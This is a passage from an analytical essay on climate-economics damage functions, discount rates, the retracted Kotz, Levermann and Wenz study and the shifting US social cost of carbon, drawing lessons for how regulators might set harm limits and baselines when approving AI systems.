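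None of this shows that the original idea fails, because ARIA did not test a gatekeeper in a wide social domain. It cancelled the machine-learning work because AI had advanced quickly, which should make proofs easier to produce, and the lack of international agreement is a political obstacle. But success with firewalls would be little evidence that the approach can handle social consequences, since a firewall's designers can specify almost everything that matters to the proof. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she wants people to be able to audit those carefully.

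## Where do the damage estimates come from?

Climate economists have argued for over thirty years about one assumption, the damage function. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called the damage functions in most IAMs "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". Economic theory gives no reason why losses should rise with the square of temperature instead of, say, the cube. Richard Tol, who developed FUND, introduced some of its equations with the words "The assumed model is". Observation can't establish the right function either, because the available data cover short periods and small changes in temperature, and nobody has observed an economy for 20 or 50 years after a rise of 5 °C.

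Modellers therefore tend to choose parameters that give small losses at low levels of warming, as most economists expect, and extend the same equation to higher temperatures. Pindyck noticed that some of the support for these expectations was circular. Nordhaus had backed his 2008 damage function with an IPCC statement that 4 °C might cost 1 to 5% of output, and the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of IAMs. Pindyck thinks this might not matter much at 2 or 3 °C, where economists roughly agree (perhaps wrongly) that losses will be small. But he calls putting 5 or 7 °C into the same equation "a completely meaningless exercise".

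### Two curves that agree at 3 °C

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), asked how far a conventional quadratic curve might mislead us. His alternative was

Ω = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T / 20.46)² + (T / 6.081)^6.754)

where Ω is again the share of output lost and T the warming. The table compares it with the quadratic in DICE-2023.

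| Warming | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss in Weitzman's function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 5 °C | 8.7% | 25% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 50% |

The gap comes from the last term in Weitzman's equation, whose high exponent makes it grow from less than 0.01 at 3 °C to about 0.91 at 6 °C. Evidence from mild warming can't show which curve is right, because at 2 °C the two differ by only 0.4% of output, which is less than the spread among published estimates for that temperature. But the choice of curve would determine whether a government unwilling to risk a fifth of world output accepted 6 °C of warming.

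At 6 °C, Weitzman's curve has no better foundation than the quadratic, because he chose its steep term to make the loss reach half of output there, which is also a judgement. Barrage and Nordhaus can reply that the choice of curve hardly affects their results, because temperatures in their scenarios stay between 1 and 4 °C for the first hundred years, and they fitted their equation to that range. This is a reasonable defence of their central projections, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the damage in a much hotter world. Even at 4 °C, Weitzman's loss is 60% larger than theirs.

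### Why more simulation does not help

Running a Monte Carlo simulation with an uncertain damage coefficient would not solve this, because every run would still use a curve of the same shape. If the DICE coefficient can vary by up to half in either direction, the losses at 6 °C range from 6% to 19%, and no run comes near 50%. For a quadratic to reach 50% at 6 °C, the coefficient would have to be four times as large. The loss at 3 °C would then be 12.5%, far above the estimate that Barrage and Nordhaus drew from the literature.

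Pindyck found a similar problem with the probabilities. He took three plausible distributions for future warming, gave them the same mean and variance, and got very different values for what society should pay to prevent the warming. The modeller could include both damage curves and weight them. With equal weights, the expected loss at 6 °C is 31%, but nobody has data for choosing the weights.

Such simulations can show which inputs affect the answer most, and so where more research would be useful. Including both curves also stops a decision-maker from treating either one as known. Pindyck therefore goes a little too far when he concludes that we learn nothing from the simulations, but he is right that they add no evidence about what happens at 6 °C.

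### Sectors, past weather and expert opinion

Some economists estimate each kind of damage separately and add up the results. Rennert and colleagues (2022) did this in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, using a model called GIVE. For deaths, they combined studies of how heat and cold affect death rates with projections of population and temperature, then put a money value on each extra death. They made similar calculations for farming, the energy people use to heat and cool buildings, and sea-level rise. Deaths account for about $90 of their estimate of $185 per tonne of CO2, farming for $84, energy for $9 and sea-level rise for $2.

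A reader can check each part of the estimate and see which ones are worth arguing about, but anything left out counts as zero. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that the studies behind DICE generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. Keen, one of the field's harshest critics, sums up the objection as "it's what you don't count that counts". *Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK*, from the London School of Economics, describes existing estimates as "fragmented, incomplete and deeply uncertain" and offers a way to value climate risks much more completely.

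Other economists look for the effect of weather on the whole economy. They collect records of output and temperature for many places over many years, and use regression to test whether a place grew more slowly in years that were unusually hot for it. Comparing each place with itself removes much of the influence of lasting differences such as geography. This method can pick up effects that nobody thought to list. However, a hot year may be a poor guide to a hotter climate. Farmers can adapt to lasting warmth by planting different crops, and lasting warmth has effects that a single hot year doesn't, such as sea level rise.

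Economists can also ask experts to estimate the damage. When Nordhaus did so in a survey published in 1994, natural scientists gave estimates 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists. Experts can consider possibilities for which no data exist, but their average answer depends heavily on whom the researcher asks. Pindyck would still rather rely on experts, perhaps with a simple model to help. He would ask them for rough probabilities of a catastrophic outcome and for its likely size. He argues that the equations in an IAM are only the modeller's own expert opinion in a form that looks more scientific.

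DICE-2023 mixes these kinds of evidence. A synthesis of published studies gives a loss of 1.62% of output at 3 °C, and a separate study of climate tipping points adds 1%. Barrage and Nordhaus then add 0.5% on their own judgement, to cover uncertainty and effects that the studies omit, which brings the total to 3.12%. Nearly half of that total comes from outside the synthesis.

Even a synthesis of damage estimates can mislead, because some published figures repeat earlier ones. *Few and not so far between*, a meta-analysis, found that duplicates and missing variables had made the damage curve look too flat. Its preferred curve raised the social cost of carbon to three or four times the value in the 2013 version of DICE. The size of the correction depended greatly on how the analysts treated speculative estimates for warming above 4 °C, so the result was least certain at the temperatures where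 Pindyck says there is no evidence.

### Does warming lower output or slow its growth?

Suppose that an economy normally grows by 2% a year and that a single hot year cuts this to 1%. If heat affects only the level of output, the economy grows by about 3% the next year and catches up. If heat affects growth, the economy returns to growing at 2% and never recovers the lost 1%. If every year is hot, a level effect keeps output 1% below where it would have been, but a growth effect lowers it by roughly another 1% each year, so after 50 years it is 39% below.

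DICE treats damage mostly as a reduction in the level of output rather than its growth rate, according to *Approximate calculations of the net economic impact of global warming mitigation targets*. Pindyck expects warming to affect growth, since it can destroy things permanently and divert money to coping with heat and away from research and investment. He cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years in which higher temperatures reduced growth rates.

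Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature Relationship*, tested whether past data can show how temperature affects GDP. They estimated 800 plausible versions of the regression, varying the shape of the temperature effect, the controls for trends, and whether temperature affects the level of GDP or its growth. They then checked how well each version predicted data they had held back. Many versions, including some with no temperature effect, were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but their projections for 2100 differed widely. Among the best-performing growth models, the 95% range ran from a loss of 84% of output to a gain of 359%. The level models clustered around losses of 1 to 3%.

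The versions without temperature could have done well even if heat does harm. Recessions, wars and policy changes cause most of the variation in growth, so adding a real effect of temperature might barely improve a prediction. The test shows that good predictions of past output are a poor reason to trust a projection for 2100. Newell and colleagues also found that versions allowing for delayed effects pointed towards level effects, which supports the smaller losses but doesn't rule out the larger ones.

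### The Kotz, Levermann and Wenz estimate

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), tried to improve on these regressions in *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in *Nature* in April 2024. According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), they used data for regions within countries, and included weather extremes and daily variation as well as averages. They also estimated how long each effect on growth lasts, instead of assuming that it disappears at once or continues forever. They projected that mid-century incomes would be 19% lower than without further climate change (likely range 11 to 29%), which amounts to $38 trillion a year in damage. For 2100 they projected a 62% loss of income, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates.

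That November, the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) adopted their damage function for its long-term scenarios. NGFS is a group of central banks and financial supervisors, now with 147 members, and its scenarios help them and commercial banks examine climate risks. NGFS (2024) told users that losses from gradual warming had "significantly increased" as a result. According to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, the estimated loss with 3 °C of warming at the end of the century rose from 7–14% to around 30%.

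In *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) showed that much of the estimate depended on Uzbekistan. The Daily Herald reported that they reran the analysis without each country in turn, and that most removals made little difference. Without Uzbekistan, however, the projected loss for 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, and the loss for 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, according to Caspian Post's *Faulty Uzbekistan Data Undermines Dire Forecast in Climate Study*. In the data, Uzbekistan's output fell by nearly 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by over 90% in 2010. By comparison, World Bank figures for the past 40 years put the country's yearly growth between −0.2% and 7.7%, the news agency Fergana reported.

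PIK traced the problem to Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999. These had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for purchasing power, which created a large jump between 1999 and 2000. A small country can have this much influence because a standard regression minimises the sum of squared errors. A growth figure that is wrong by 90 percentage points counts 900 times as much as one that is wrong by 3, so the fitted curve moves towards the wrong growth figure for the weather Uzbekistan had that year.

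Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, raised a separate objection. Nearby regions often share the same weather and recessions, so data from a hundred of them contain much less information than a hundred independent observations would. Schötz argued that, after a proper correction for this correlation, the results would no longer be statistically significant. An operator who assumes that ten million households will respond independently to a message makes the same mistake.

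In August 2025 the authors published a revision that corrected the Uzbek figures, removed growth rates calculated across two data sources, added a control for trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 km of each other. The estimated mid-century loss fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened to between 6 and 31%. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) put the yearly damage at $32 trillion, about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C, down from six times in the original. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still did not account for strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that correlations weakened with distance.

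Removing Uzbekistan gave an estimate of 6%. The revision gave 17%, but it changed the controls as well as correcting Uzbekistan's data. According to the revised paper, the estimate now stays within the main range of uncertainty if Uzbekistan is left out. That makes the revised version more robust, although a range of 6 to 31% still leaves room for a lot of disagreement.

On 3 December 2025 the authors retracted the paper, acknowledging that the changes were "too substantial for a correction". PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepted full responsibility for the original oversight and said they would submit a new version for peer review. The authors maintain that damage by mid-century will be large, exceed the cost of preventing it, and fall hardest on poor regions.

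### What failed in the estimate, and what failed in its adoption

The estimate contained a data error and a method error, and peer reviewers missed both. The authors or reviewers could have found the data error by leaving out one country at a time, as the critics later did. Correcting the Uzbek figures would not have fixed the method, which would still have understated the uncertainty.

NGFS's decision to use the estimate would deserve criticism even if the data had been perfect. NGFS based the losses in its scenarios, which supervisors use in many countries, on a paper that was less than seven months old and whose projection for 2100 was about three times as large as earlier ones. It was following a policy of using the most recent evidence, and it warned users that the losses left out sea-level rise, tipping points and future adaptation. These warnings were accurate, but a bank could not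 learn from them how much the results depended on one paper. Publishing a second set of losses from an older damage function would have made that obvious.

After the critiques appeared, NGFS told users that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results" and still had to go through peer review. This was fair for the central estimate, but the likely range had widened from 18 percentage points to 25. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) advised users to take the retraction into account. It also stressed that its scenarios are not forecasts and that banks remain responsible for their own risk management. Results that don't include the disputed losses were unaffected. NGFS announced a new independent scientific advisory committee and promised an updated method with the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026.

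In July 2026 NGFS made scenario work one of three priorities in a new strategy. By 19 October it had not published the replacement, so for most of 2026 its latest long-term scenarios still contained loss estimates from a retracted paper. The repair took at least ten months, and an institution that relies on a consequence model needs to decide beforehand what it will do if part of the model turns out to be wrong.

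### Is doubt about the damage a reason to relax?

Researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, reply in *Climate economics isn't broken* (2026) that their own estimates agree with the Kotz paper in sign and order of magnitude. They used different data, so the Uzbek error cannot explain the agreement. They also praise the Kotz paper for its regional detail and for examining how long damage persists, and they point out that most such research leaves out tipping points. They mention a 2026 critique from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for American banks, which contends that the Kotz paper exaggerated losses by adding up delayed effects over too many years. The banks have an interest in lower numbers, but the objection raises the unresolved question about levels and growth again and deserves an answer on its merits.

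The EDHEC argument is good evidence that warming does serious economic damage, but it's weaker support for any particular number, since figures as far apart as 6% and 31% are also of roughly the same order of magnitude. That level of precision is often enough for a government deciding whether to cut emissions at all, but a bank supervisor setting a capital requirement, or a gatekeeper with a fixed limit on acceptable harm, needs a more exact estimate.

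Research since Pindyck's first critique has given economists much more evidence about damages, at least for moderate warming. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (November 2026), used daily temperatures and output from 1,659 regions to correct a common shortcut. Many projections add the same yearly average warming to every day, although summers in much of the northern mid-latitudes are warming faster than the year as a whole. Allowing for the seasons lowers projected annual growth around mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points, with a range of 0.015 to 0.088, which makes the estimated damage about 16% higher than the shortcut gives. This result applies to mid-century and does not reduce the uncertainty about damages at 6 °C.

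Other results from regional regressions are now in dispute. Pielke (2026), in *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, argues that major errors in two papers by Callahan and Mankin justify retracting both. One estimated global losses from heatwaves, and the other used the method to assign $28 trillion of losses to 111 fossil fuel companies. Pielke's argument builds on a reanalysis by two statisticians, but he published it only a month ago, and it is too early to treat either paper as refuted. Still, the field clearly needs the kind of checking that the Kotz paper eventually received. Chang and colleagues also list long-term economic effects and adaptation as open problems.

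None of this makes it safe to assume that damage will be small. Correcting the uncertainty in the Kotz paper raised the top of its range as well as lowering the bottom. Pindyck objects to presenting a precise number as if someone had measured it, but he also rejects waiting for better estimates. He compares emission cuts to insurance, and accepts an imperfect carbon tax as a starting point that governments could adjust as they learn more.

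### From damage functions to harm functions

A regulator who wanted to approve AI systems based on their consequences would need a harm function, which converts an AI's capabilities or actions into an amount of harm. Anyone fitting one would face the same problem as Nordhaus and Weitzman, because most recorded incidents are mild compared with the ones a regulator most wants to prevent, and they involved systems less capable than the one awaiting approval. Two harm functions could fit all of those incidents and still give estimates for the new system that differ by a factor of four, as the two damage functions do at 6 °C.

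Capability is also harder to measure than temperature. Six degrees of warming is twice as much as three, so the claim that damage rises with the square of warming has a definite meaning, but a score of 80 on an AI benchmark doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 40. If the designers add harder questions, the scores change, and a gentle curve of harm against score can become steep even though the systems and the harm are the same.

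The argument about levels and growth also applies to harm from AI. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computers for a week, the loss ends once the hospital restores them. But if repeated attacks make patients unwilling to share their records, each attack does lasting harm, which an analyst who counted only the immediate losses would miss.

A record of AI incidents may well contain a few very large ones, so the Kotz case suggests that an analyst should remove them one at a time and see how much the harm function changes. A regulator could require this test before using the function and compare the result with at least one rival estimate. These checks matter more for AI than for climate because a regulator cannot take back permission to publish a model's weights, whereas NGFS can replace its scenarios.

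Developers, unlike climate scientists, can sometimes run a small trial first, for instance by giving a new system to a few thousand people. But a small trial won't reveal harm that arises only when millions of people use the system, or when competitors respond to it.

Pindyck's objection is much weaker in a bounded engineering domain. The heat that a current produces in a power cable rises with the square of the current, a relationship that follows from physics. Engineers can also load a sample cable until it fails, so they have data on severe cases as well as mild ones. A gatekeeper for a grid AI may not need a harm function above the cable's safe limit, because the specification can forbid the AI to exceed it. The difficulty returns if someone asks how much harm a week-long blackout would do, because that depends on hospitals, water supplies and how people behave, which cable tests can't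 measure.

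## How much of the answer does the modeller choose?

Even if economists agreed on how much damage each degree of warming does, they would still have to decide how much weight to give a loss that occurs a hundred years from now. Evidence alone can't settle this, because the answer depends partly on what people owe to those born after them. This choice affects the social cost of carbon (SCC) more than almost any other input.

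### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually start from the formula behind the DICE discount rate. They call it the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who published the idea in 1928, and most of them write it as

r = δ + ηg

where δ and η are what DICE calls ρ and φ.

Consumption growth, g, is the easiest term to estimate. Pindyck puts its past rate at about 1.5 to 2%, at least for the United States, but nobody knows what it will be in the 2090s.

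Small differences in δ, the rate of pure time preference, add up over a century. With δ at 1.5%, a person's suffering a century from now counts for less than a quarter of the same suffering today, even if the two people are equally rich. At 0.1%, it counts for about 90%.

If people in 2100 consume twice as much as we do, an extra dollar will be worth half as much to them as to us if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. The choice of η can also reflect a view about inequality today. As Mastrandrea explains, an η of 1 means that losing $1 on an income of $10,000 is as bad as losing $10 on an income of $100,000. If η is 2, it is as bad as losing $100 on the larger income.

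Because η also measures aversion to risk, a modeller who raises it can increase or decrease the SCC. A higher η gives less weight to damage in a richer future, but more weight to damage in poor countries and to very bad outcomes. In PAGE, the lower weight on future damage seems to have the stronger effect, according to Mastrandrea, while in FUND the net effect depends on both η and δ.

### Stern and Nordhaus

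The best-known dispute over these values followed the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern called for immediate, drastic cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, using DICE, recommended starting with small cuts and increasing them gradually. Most of their disagreement came from the discount rate.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
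|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.73 |

Critics argued mostly about δ, which accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates. The rest comes from η and g.

Stern chose δ on ethical grounds. A person's date of birth seems a poor reason to care less about them, so Stern set δ just above zero, to allow for a small chance each year that humanity dies out for some unrelated reason. Market interest rates mainly show how people trade their own money over their own lives, and future people take no part in those markets. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, added that many discussions of discounting had overlooked these problems with market information and paid too little attention to how large the damage might be. Severe damage could leave people poorer than their grandparents,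 which would make g negative, and the Ramsey rule could then give a discount rate below zero.

Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match the return on capital, which economists can observe. If investments earn 5.5%, a government can provide $1,000 in a hundred years by investing $4.73 today. If it instead spends $249 today to prevent $1,000 of damage at that date, it gives up an investment that would have grown to more than $50,000. Nordhaus also thought Stern's values didn't fit the market evidence. If capital returned even 4%, Stern's own figures for δ and g would require an η of 3 instead of 1. He also objected to a few experts overriding the preferences people reveal when they save and invest.

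The investment argument is strong when a government would invest the money and pass the proceeds to the people harmed. But few governments run such a fund for the victims of floods in 2125. Without one, the argument shows only that those victims could have been compensated, not that their losses matter less.

Some ethical arguments go against Stern, though. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (Beckerman and Hepburn, 2007) criticises Stern for ignoring a tradition, going back to David Hume, in which people may properly care more about those close to them. Beckerman and Hepburn thought this tradition matched public attitudes across the world, and it would justify some discounting of people not yet born. Pindyck imagines John, who saves for the education of grandchildren he doesn't have yet, and Jane, who has the same income but spends it on sports cars and expensive wine. Many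 people would call John more ethical, but Pindyck points out that nothing in economics shows they are right. He treats δ as a choice for policymakers, who might set it at zero or even below.

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right one than they usually admitted. This uncertainty favours a lower rate for the distant future. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right, the $1,000 is worth $127 today on average, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.1%. Over 200 years, the same calculation gives about 1.8%. The single rate falls over longer periods because the 5.5% case adds less and less to the average.

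Experts now disagree less about the discount rate than Stern and Nordhaus did. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed specialists and found that more than three-quarters considered a rate of 2% acceptable, although most did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when recommending a rate. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) also found strong support for 2% among philosophers. That survey had only 29 participants, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, and a rate that someone finds acceptable may not be the one they prefer. Still, a government could defend 2% as a default much more easily than Stern's rate or Nordhaus's.

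### "Almost a distraction"

Pindyck takes the dispute as evidence that a modeller can use an IAM to get "almost any result one desires". He compares an SCC of $11 per tonne from Nordhaus with one of more than $200 implied by Stern's results, and attributes the difference mainly to the discount rate, although the two used different models. He calls the model itself "almost a distraction", because choosing between market rates and Stern's ethics is enough to choose between roughly $11 and $200.

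His own alternative, asking experts about catastrophic losses, has the same weakness, as he acknowledges. In his example, there is a 20% chance of losing 10% of output in fifty years, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half. The expected loss is $7.50 for every $100 of output, which counts as $3.74 today at Stern's discount rate but only 52 cents at Nordhaus's.

### The official American figure

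US governments have changed the modelling and the value choices at different times, so the history of their official SCC is a rough test of Pindyck's claim. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using an SCC after a federal court ruled on fuel efficiency standards in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Obama administration then set up an interagency working group to produce one set of figures for all agencies. The table gives the main figures. Each is in the dollars used at the time, so small differences between rows mean little.

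| Period | SCC per tonne | Discount rate | Whose damage counts | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | 3% | Everyone's | First shared estimate |
| 2013 | $33 | 3% | Everyone's | New versions of the three models |
| 2017–2020 | $1 to $8 | 7% and 3% | Americans' | New scope and an added higher rate |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Everyone's | Return to the earlier estimates |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | Everyone's | New modelling and a lower rate |
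| 2025–2026 | No official figure | None | Americans', unless the law requires more | Withdrawal from use |

The working group ran DICE, PAGE and FUND. It used a 3% discount rate because, Pindyck says, all its members could accept it, and it never claimed that the rate was correct. It kept that rate in 2013, so the rise in its estimate of the social cost of carbon to $33 came from changes to the models. Some of that rise reflected new research, but revising the models also involves judgement, especially about damage.

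In 2017 President Trump disbanded the group and told agencies to follow guidance from 2003, which recommended rates of 3% and 7% and a focus on effects within the United States. EPA kept similar models and assumptions, and in a 2019 rule on power plants it used $8 at the 3% rate and $1 at 7%. The drop to $8 came from leaving out damage outside the country, not from new science.

A climate model cannot settle whether a government should count harm to people in other countries, and there are serious arguments on both sides. A government answers to its own citizens, and other countries may not reciprocate if it cuts emissions for their benefit. But damage abroad can also hurt Americans, for instance through trade, and a country that counts harm to others has a better case for asking them to do the same.

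President Biden brought the group back in 2021. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) set interim values by restoring the group's earlier estimates and adjusting them for inflation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Social Cost of Carbon Gets an Interim Update* lists them as $51 at a 3% discount rate and $76 at 2.5%. The official figure at 3% therefore rose about sixfold, again without new climate science.

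The 2023 increase in the social cost of carbon (SCC) reflected both science and modelling choices. EPA published its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) to support a rule on oil and gas pollution. Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* attributes the rise from $51 to $190 largely to a lower discount rate and better science. The two effects can be roughly separated using figures from the Congressional Research Service. With the discount rate held at 2.5%, the SCC for a tonne emitted in 2030 rose from $89 to $140 in 2020 dollars, or by 57%. Lowering the rate to 1.5% then raised it to $380. Some of the 57% may also be due to a change in EPA's discounting method rather than to climate science and damage research.

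In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group again and withdrew its estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly required (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). He wrote that where a court requires an agency to count emissions, the agency should not put a money value on their effects, because the uncertainties are too great. He expected the cases that needed a money value to be "few to none".

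Pindyck had already raised several of the uncertainties on Clark's list, including future growth, technology and the discount rate. But Clark also listed doubt about whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, and the evidence that they are is far better than the evidence for any discount rate. He offered no new estimate, and when an agency compares costs and benefits in dollars, leaving climate damage out has the same effect as valuing it at zero. The rule from the earlier example, which costs $40 million and prevents a million tonnes of emissions, would pass on climate benefits alone at $51 or $190 a tonne, but would fail at $8 or with no value at all.

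The White House still listed Clark's memo among its guidance in July 2026. By then EPA had repealed its greenhouse gas standards for cars along with the endangerment finding, its earlier conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. EPA estimated that this would save Americans money, but *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, estimated that it would cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years. In October the GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) reviewed another rule, which partly repealed carbon standards for power plants. Agencies are still making decisions that affect the climate, but they have no agreed figure for the damage.

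### What the defenders of IAMs get right

This history supports much of Pindyck's argument, since the choices of discount rate and scope moved the official figure more than the science did. But the modelling mattered too. At unchanged discount rates, revised models raised the SCC by 57% in 2013 and by up to 57% again in 2023. The GIVE model's wide range also comes from uncertainty that remains after the modeller fixes a near-term discount rate.

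*Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon* (Frances Moore and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,823 published estimates with a survey of the researchers behind them. The researchers thought the published figures were too low on average, partly because too few studies had tried different model structures. After adjusting for this and for the researchers' views on discounting, Moore and colleagues got a mean of $283 per tonne, compared with $132 in the published work. Model structure clearly matters, although the adjustment relies on the judgement of people who build such models.

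Pindyck expected Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, who wrote for the same 2015 journal symposium, to find him too harsh. He fairly sets out the usual defence of IAMs, which is that every model simplifies, and that a problem as complicated as climate change makes some model more necessary. Defenders also argue that experts who reject IAMs still have models in their heads, so it is better to write the assumptions down. Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models for AI in much the same way.

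Pindyck replies that an imperfect model might be better than none if its users were honest about its limits, but that a large computer model tends to make guesses look like science. His example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s study that predicted economic decline as the world ran out of resources. Its computer model largely left out how people use less of a resource and find substitutes when its price rises. Many people trusted the model anyway, and Pindyck thinks they did so because it ran on a computer.

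He is right about the danger, but an agency has to accept or reject each rule whether or not it has a model. If it rejects a rule that would cut emissions for $40 a tonne and have no other benefits, it has acted as if a tonne does less than $40 of damage. An explicit estimate at least lets people see and dispute that judgement.

In 2017, the US National Academies proposed a way to make the modeller's judgement easier to see. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* explains that they recommended splitting the calculation into four modules: population and the economy, climate, damage, and discounting. They also wanted the government to state the uncertainty at each step and let outside researchers examine the code. Someone who accepts the climate and damage modules but rejects a 2% discount rate can replace only the discounting module and see how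 the result changes. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), one reviewer, Cropper, found that EPA had adopted all the short-term recommendations.

These reforms made it possible to tell how much of the earlier increase came from a lower discount rate, which is useful even to people who think the rate was wrong. They didn't protect the estimate from politics, and the government withdrew it about fourteen months after EPA published it.

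### The same predictions, a different verdict

The discount rate will matter less for many AI decisions than for climate policy, because the harm would come sooner. Stern's rate reduces the weight of a loss five years away by 7%, and Nordhaus's reduces it by 23%. That difference is small compared with most uncertainties about AI, but it would be large for a decision that could affect people centuries from now.

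An AI gatekeeper involves other free choices. Ammann suggests that a safety specification could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual", meaning what would happen if the AI did not act. Someone still has to choose the limit, the period it covers and what counts as doing nothing.

Suppose an AI proposes to install a security update at a city's water plant tonight. The update has a 0.3% chance of causing an outage this week and no risk after that. If nobody installs it, attackers have a 0.1% chance each week of using the flaw it fixes to cause an outage. Engineers could test the update for a week and then install it themselves, with a 0.05% chance of an outage. The gatekeeper blocks any action that raises the chance of an outage by more than 0.1 percentage points.

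| Period | What happens without the AI | Chance with the AI | Chance without it | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Nobody installs the update | 0.3% | 0.1% | +0.2 points | Refuse |
| 10 weeks | Nobody installs the update | 0.3% | 1.0% | −0.7 points | Approve |
| 10 weeks | Engineers install it after a week | 0.3% | 0.15% | +0.15 points | Refuse |

The model predicts the same risks throughout, and a verifier could prove that every number in the table follows from it. The verdict changes because someone chose a different period or baseline. The baseline is partly a question of fact, since the plant's managers may know whether the engineers have time to do the work. But if the engineers could do it and probably won't, the regulator has to decide whether the AI should get credit for doing it instead.

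Baselines cause more trouble when a regulator approves the release of an AI system. Suppose two developers have similar systems. Releasing either one would raise the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack from 2% to 3%, and releasing both would raise it to 3.2%. If each developer assumes the other will release anyway, each can say that its own system adds only 0.2 percentage points. Both systems would then pass a limit of 0.5 points, even though together they would add 1.2. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each system with a world in which neither developer releases, or by judging the two together.

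The limit on harm also needs a unit, such as per action or per year. Under a limit of one chance in a million per action, an AI that takes a thousand actions a day could still have about a 30% chance of causing harm within a year. A yearly limit would prevent this, but someone would then have to divide the allowed risk among the actions.

The choice of whose losses to count may matter even more for AI than for carbon. If the harm from an AI release would be spread evenly across the world's population, a country with 1% of that population would miss 99% of the harm by counting only its own citizens.

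A gatekeeper that looks only at harm also ignores what people lose when it refuses. Suppose a medical AI would prevent 40 deaths a year but has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that kills 1,000 people. The fault would kill an average of 10 people a year, so a regulator who weighs lives saved against lives lost would approve the AI. A regulator who allows at most a 0.1% chance of a thousand deaths would refuse it. Both positions are defensible, since many people think society should take special care to avoid large disasters. But the second regulator puts no value on the 40 lives, much as an agency following Clark's memo puts no value on avoided warming.

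### Who should choose?

The developer is a poor candidate to make these choices, because it gains from approval and could look for the baseline that makes its system seem safest. The modeller is an expert in predicting what will happen, but this gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should accept. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate over acceptable risks and specifications, and is interested in formal bargaining methods for combining their views when they disagree. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues likewise favour a more inclusive and deliberative approach to long-term climate policy decisions.

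A public process could settle some of these choices before any particular system comes up for approval. People don't need to know which company will benefit to debate a yearly limit on serious harm, a minimum assessment period, or whether harm abroad counts. They could also set a standard baseline for each type of decision. For a software update, the baseline could be what the staff would ordinarily do. Setting the value of forgone benefits in advance is harder, because a medical system and a video generator offer such different things. But people could still decide whether a large enough benefit can ever justify exceeding the limit on harm, and who may make that exception.

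Choices made early can still be reversed. Three presidential orders reversed American policy on the SCC within eight years. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could set the estimates, methods or discount rates by law, which would be harder for a new president to undo. But a legislature may be slow to correct a mistake, and AI changes faster than the climate does. One compromise would be for legislators to set the limit on harm and define who counts, and for a regulator to update the baselines and periods after public consultation.

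Regulators can also check whether a disputed choice affects a given case. US agencies often published the SCC at several discount rates, so readers could see whether a rule passed at every rate. A gatekeeper could run each proposal with every baseline and period that the public process had left open. If the update to the water plant passed every time, the disagreement would not affect the decision. If the verdict changed, as it does in the table, the gatekeeper could hold the update and ask the plant's managers whether their engineers will really install it next week.

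## What happens when rare disasters dominate the result?

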